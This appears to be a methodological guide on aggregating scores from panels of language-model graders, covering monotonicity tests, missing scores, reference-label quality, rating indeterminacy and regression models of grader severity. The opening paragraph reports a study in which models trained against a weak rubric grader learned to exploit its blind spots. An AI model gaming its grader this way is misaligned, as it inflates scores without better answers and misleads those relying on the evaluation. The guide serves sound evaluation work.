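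A panel of graders not used in training can reveal when a model has learned to exploit its training grader, as long as the panel doesn't share that grader's blind spots. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific questions against one grader with a rubric, then checked by three strong models from different developers. When the training grader was weak, much of the gain in its scores did not carry over to the other three. A stronger training grader reduced this problem, but graders that used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. The rubric left out some important faults, so every grader that followed it missed them, regardless of developer.

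In the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, giving a grader even a few correct answers was more effective than adding graders. They went back to a single grader and included the known answer in its prompt for some of the problems. With known answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed high throughout the long training run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Each of those problems has one correct number as its answer. For advice, essays or summaries, the nearest equivalent to known answers is a sample of outputs labelled by experts, but a fluent answer can also mislead experts.

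## Testing and reporting the combined score

Filtering outliers, standardising scores or having graders vote again can make the combined score non-monotone, even if the formula is monotone. The evaluator should therefore test the finished pipeline as well as the formula.

### Testing monotonicity directly

Three graders who each use five grades can produce 125 grade vectors. For each vector, the test raises each grader's score in turn by one step, unless it is already at the top grade, and checks that the combined score does not fall. Each grader has four upward steps for each of the 25 combinations of the other two grades, which makes 100 comparisons per grader and 300 in all. Larger increases need no separate test because they are made up of single steps.

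The rule that drops any score more than 2 points from the median and averages the rest fails 24 of the 300 comparisons. In half of them, raising a high score moves it out of range, so the rule drops it, as in the earlier examples of this rule. In the other half, raising a low score brings it back into range. For example, the scores 1, 4 and 4 give 4 because the rule drops the 1. If the first grader raises the 1 to a 2, the rule keeps that score and the result falls to 3.33. The test should ignore differences of less than about a billionth, which come from the computer's rounding.

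Learned rules often take continuous scores, so the evaluator cannot test every combination. The evaluator can instead sample a vector of scores, raise one grader's score from the bottom of the scale to the top in small steps while holding the others fixed, and check whether the combined score ever falls. Comparing only two random points can miss a fall. With the outlier rule and two scores of 2, for example, the combined score rises from 2 to 2.67 and then drops back to 2 as the third score goes from 2 to 5, so comparing only the endpoints shows no change. If 3,000 random sweeps show no fall, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than one sweep in 1,000 would show one. Some of the starting vectors should come from real outputs, because random vectors may rarely resemble them.

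These tests examine one output at a time, so they miss faults that arise when the pipeline standardises scores or estimates weights from the whole batch. To find those, the evaluator can raise one grader's score for one output in a real batch, rerun the pipeline and check that this output has not dropped below any output it previously beat.

### Checking each grader's direction

To check that a grader's higher scores don't indicate lower quality, the evaluator groups the labelled outputs by the grader's score and plots the mean reference label for each group. Grouping by label and plotting the mean score is a weaker test, which even the earlier grader that gave high scores to fluent nonsense would pass.

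The plot for all outputs can hide a reversal in one subgroup. Suppose a grader gives these scores to 170 labelled answers:

| Grade | Short answers | Mean label | Long answers | Mean label | Mean label, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 2.8 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.6 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 40 | 4.6 | 20 | 3.1 | 4.10 |

The last column rises at every step, but long answers with a 5 are worse on average than long answers with a 4. If labels within a group have a standard deviation of 1, the drop of 0.7 is 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive, especially if the evaluator has made many comparisons. Three graders, four subgroups and four steps between grades make 48 comparisons, and if no step made a real difference, chance would produce a drop this large in 0.6 of them on average. The evaluator should choose the subgroups in advance and label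 more long answers with a 4 or 5 before acting. With 80 of each, the same drop would be 4.4 standard errors, and the evaluator could then treat this grader's 4s and 5s as the same grade for long answers.

When graders share errors, the direction can also depend on the other scores. With enough labels, the evaluator can repeat the plot using only outputs that received the same pair of grades from the other two graders.

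### Comparing rules on held-out labels

The next step is to compare the candidate rules on labelled outputs not used to fit them. Suppose two rules each pass or fail 200 such outputs. Both are right on 150, only the first is right on 22, only the second on 12, and neither on 16. Their accuracies are 86% and 81%.

To check whether the 5-point gap exceeds noise, the evaluator draws 200 outputs with replacement from the original 200, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each output keeps its label and all its scores, so both rules are compared on the same outputs. The middle 95% of the gaps runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the second rule could still be better. About 520 outputs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, if the rules' results differed as often as they do here.

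If several outputs answer the same prompt, the evaluator should resample prompts instead of outputs, since answers to one prompt tend to be good or bad together. An evaluator who tries ten rules and keeps the best also needs fresh labels to measure that rule's accuracy, because part of its lead over the other nine is probably luck.

### Missing scores and changing panels

A missing score should not be recorded as zero, because we learn little about the output from its absence, and zero is below the lowest score a grader can give on a scale from 1 to 5. If two graders give 4 and the third score is missing, recording a zero lowers the mean from 4 to 2.67.

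Dropping the missing score is better, but it changes the panel. If the third grader usually scores one point below the other two, an output's mean rises by a third of a point without that grader. If the third grader fails to score 20% of one system's outputs and none of another's, the first system gains 0.07 points on average even though its answers are no better. Policies that exclude graders have the same effect on a larger scale. Under *DLawBench*'s exclusion rule, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic share only one of the three graders. The safest comparison of two systems uses only the graders who scored both.

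One way to estimate a missing score is to take the mean of the other graders' scores and adjust it by the missing grader's usual difference from that mean. This assumes that the grader fails for reasons unrelated to the output's quality, which is doubtful when a model refuses to grade the most dangerous outputs.

A monotone rule lets the evaluator avoid that assumption. The evaluator calculates the combined score twice, first with the missing score at the bottom of the scale and then with it at the top. Whatever score the grader would have given, the combined score must lie between these two results. If both are on the same side of the pass mark, the missing score cannot change whether the result is a pass or a fail.

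### An example from raw scores to report

Suppose three language models each grade six answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Before grading starts, the evaluator decides to take the median of each answer's scores, pass answers with a median of at least 4, retry a failed grader once, and send an answer to an expert if its highest and lowest scores are 3 or more points apart.

| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Median | Highest minus lowest | Panel's verdict |
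|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Pass |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Pass |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| D | 4 | 5 | missing | 4 or 5 | at least 1 | Pass |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Pass, disputed |
| F | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Fail |

The third grader fails twice on answer D, leaving its score missing. The median is 5 if the missing score is a 5 and 4 otherwise, so D passes either way. With the mean, the missing score would matter, because the result could be anything from 3.33 to 4.67. Averaging the two available scores gives 4.5, but this favors D, because the third grader never scores higher than either of the others on the other five answers.

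Answer E passes with a median of 5, although one grader gave it the lowest possible score. Suppose the expert gives E a 2 because it cites a court case that does not exist, an error only the third grader noticed. The report should show the panel's 5 and the expert's 2 side by side. Replacing the 5 with the 2 would hide the panel's mistake from anyone who wants to know how reliable the panel is.

The evaluator can then report that four of the six answers passed the panel and three passed after review. The 95% interval for the panel's pass rate runs from 22% to 96%, so six answers give very little evidence about the system that wrote them. The results also depend on the rule. Under the mean or the minimum, A would pass, D might pass, and the other four would fail.

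An expert who reviews only disputed answers cannot find errors that all the graders share. The evaluator should therefore add a random sample of undisputed answers to the expert's list.

Bousetouane's software instead has the model jurors vote again when they disagree. A second vote may correct a careless score, but it may also lead the one juror that detected a fault to drop its objection, so the evaluator should keep the first scores. Voting again can also break monotonicity. Under the 3-point limit, the scores 2, 4 and 4 stand and give a 4. If the third juror gives a 5 instead, the gap triggers a new vote, which could end in a 3.

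### Questioning the reference label

All the checks against labels treat the label as correct, but it is often the mean or majority of a few people's scores. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, show how much a label's quality can vary with the task. They had 162 people work with language models on three tasks, after telling some of them that the model was stronger or weaker than it was. GPT-5 scored the submissions, and for each task three people also scored 54 of them using the same rubric.

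The table gives rank correlations. The last column estimates how well a fourth person would have matched the mean of the three. The estimate is r√3/√(1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between two people. This formula assumes that the people are equally reliable, and it is only approximate for ranks.

| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the mean of three people | A fourth person and the mean of three (estimate) |
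|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a target image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, since the first two columns average 0.298 and 0.301. But the first column compares individual people with each other, while the second compares GPT-5 with the mean of three people, which is less noisy and therefore easier to match. Compared with the last column, GPT-5 did slightly better than a person on images and less than half as well on messages and acronyms. With 54 submissions, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so neither shortfall is certain. It is also possible that GPT-5's scores on those two tasks were unrelated to people's.

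They also describe agreement between people as the practical ceiling for an automated grader, but GPT-5 exceeded it on images. The real ceiling is higher because averaging several people's scores removes some of their individual noise. By the same approximation, a grader that perfectly captured what the three people had in common would reach a correlation of about 0.73 for messages and 0.68 for acronyms, so people's disagreement doesn't fully explain the low correlations on those tasks.

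The correlation between GPT-5's scores and people's scores was 0.179 on work done with GPT models and 0.483 on work done with Claude models. With 27 cases in each subgroup, chance would produce a gap this large nearly a quarter of the time.

### Outputs with more than one defensible rating

People sometimes disagree with a label because the instructions allow more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the rubric and harmless on another, and a careful rater may consider both ratings reasonable. Most studies use forced choice, which makes the rater pick one. The alternative is to ask for every rating the rater considers defensible, called a response set.

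Forced choice can favour the wrong grader. Suppose people rate 60 of 100 comments clearly harmless, 20 clearly toxic and 20 open to either reading. When forced to choose, they label the 20 ambiguous comments "harmless". Model X has the same response sets but labels the ambiguous comments "toxic" when forced. Model Y rates the ambiguous comments clearly harmless and also misses 10 of the clearly toxic ones.

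| | Agreement with people, forced choice | Agreement with people on what to remove, if a filter removes anything that could be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 100% |
| Model Y | 90% | 70% |

An evaluator who relies on forced choice would select Y, even though X interprets every comment as people do. More forced-choice ratings would not help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if raters have instructions for choosing when several ratings seem right.

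They tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the published version, with nine commercial models, the grader selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best grader on toxicity when judged by response sets but came seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice, but its decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

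These losses depend on simulated human response sets, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers varied the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in language models. When this probability was below about 0.2, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The 31% therefore indicates how large the loss could be, and the loss on a particular task depends on how often people see two defensible answers.

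The simplest remedy is to complete the instructions, for example by adding a "maybe" option and stating when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can give response sets, which list every rating they consider acceptable. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample. In the tests, about 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit. The same problem can affect the choice of an aggregation rule. If experts accept either a 3 or a 4 for an output, the evaluator should not count a combined score of 4 as an error just because the majority chose 3.

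### Separating graders from outputs with regression

When graders disagree, the evaluator will want to know whether they differ in severity or in what they consider good. Agreement statistics don't distinguish the two. Suppose one grader scores three outputs 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha for interval scales is exactly 0, the value expected by chance. Subtracting 2 points from each of the second grader's scores raises it to 1, which is perfect agreement.

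Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression to separate these sources of disagreement. Their model gives each score a position φ on a hidden scale and divides the scale into grades at cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on:

log-odds that the score is j or lower = cⱼ − φ,

φ = average + grader + system + item + (grader × item).

The grader term is the grader's general leniency, the system term is how good the model under test is, and the item term is how easy the question is. The last term accounts for a grader being unusually lenient or harsh on a particular question. The cutpoints, like the thresholds in the Rasch model, need not be equally spaced.

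If c₃ is 0.5 and φ is 0 for a typical grader, that grader has a 38% chance of giving a 4 or higher. For the same output, the chance is 62% for a grader with a leniency of +1 and 18% for one with a leniency of −1.

The regression can separate graders from systems only if their scores overlap. Imagine two graders who both score two systems, with these averages:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
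| Grader 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Grader 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Grader 1 is one point more lenient, and X is half a point better. If grader 1 had scored only X and grader 2 only Y, the averages would be 4.0 and 2.5, and the evaluator couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to the graders. If instead grader 2 gave X 2.5 and Y 3.0, each grader would prefer a different system. A grader × system term measures this disagreement, and it is the term to examine when a grader and a system come from the same developer. It doesn't show which grader is right, so the evaluator still needs human scores to compare against. An error that every grader shares, such as a preference for long answers, will look like quality unless the regression includes length as a separate term.

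Some graders score only a few outputs, so their apparent severity may be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues handle this by partial pooling, which pulls each grader's estimate towards the average for that type of grader, human or model. In the simpler case of normally distributed scores, suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for graders' true severities and 1 for single scores. A grader who seems one point harsher than average after 4 outputs is then estimated to be half a point harsher. If the observed gap is still one point after 40 outputs, the estimate is 0.91 points.

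All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the model but not how well it fits real graders. The model also assumes a particular form for the errors. It is most useful for checking a panel or comparing systems whose panels differ. An evaluator can use it this way and still combine each output's scores with a median.

### What to publish

Evaluators should report the rule in enough detail for someone else to reproduce every combined score. This includes the formula, the pass mark, the order of steps if there are several criteria, and how they handle ties, missing scores and disputes. They should also report which of these decisions they made before seeing the scores.

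The individual scores are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can then apply a different rule. In the example with six answers, they would find that the pass rate depends heavily on the choice of the median. The individual reference labels are useful for the same reason, since a majority label of "pass" doesn't show whether the experts voted three to none or two to one.

For each output, the report should show the spread of the scores next to the combined score, because a combined score of 4 can come from graders who agree (4, 4 and 4) or disagree (1, 4 and 5). If a model graded each output several times, the report should also show how much its scores varied between runs, since an average hides this variation. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistent single graders are with themselves across several tasks.

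The report should give the exact version, prompt and settings of each model on the panel, and the date of grading, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. For human graders, it should give their expertise and any stake in the result. A table of missing scores by grader and system lets readers see whether some systems had an easier panel than others.
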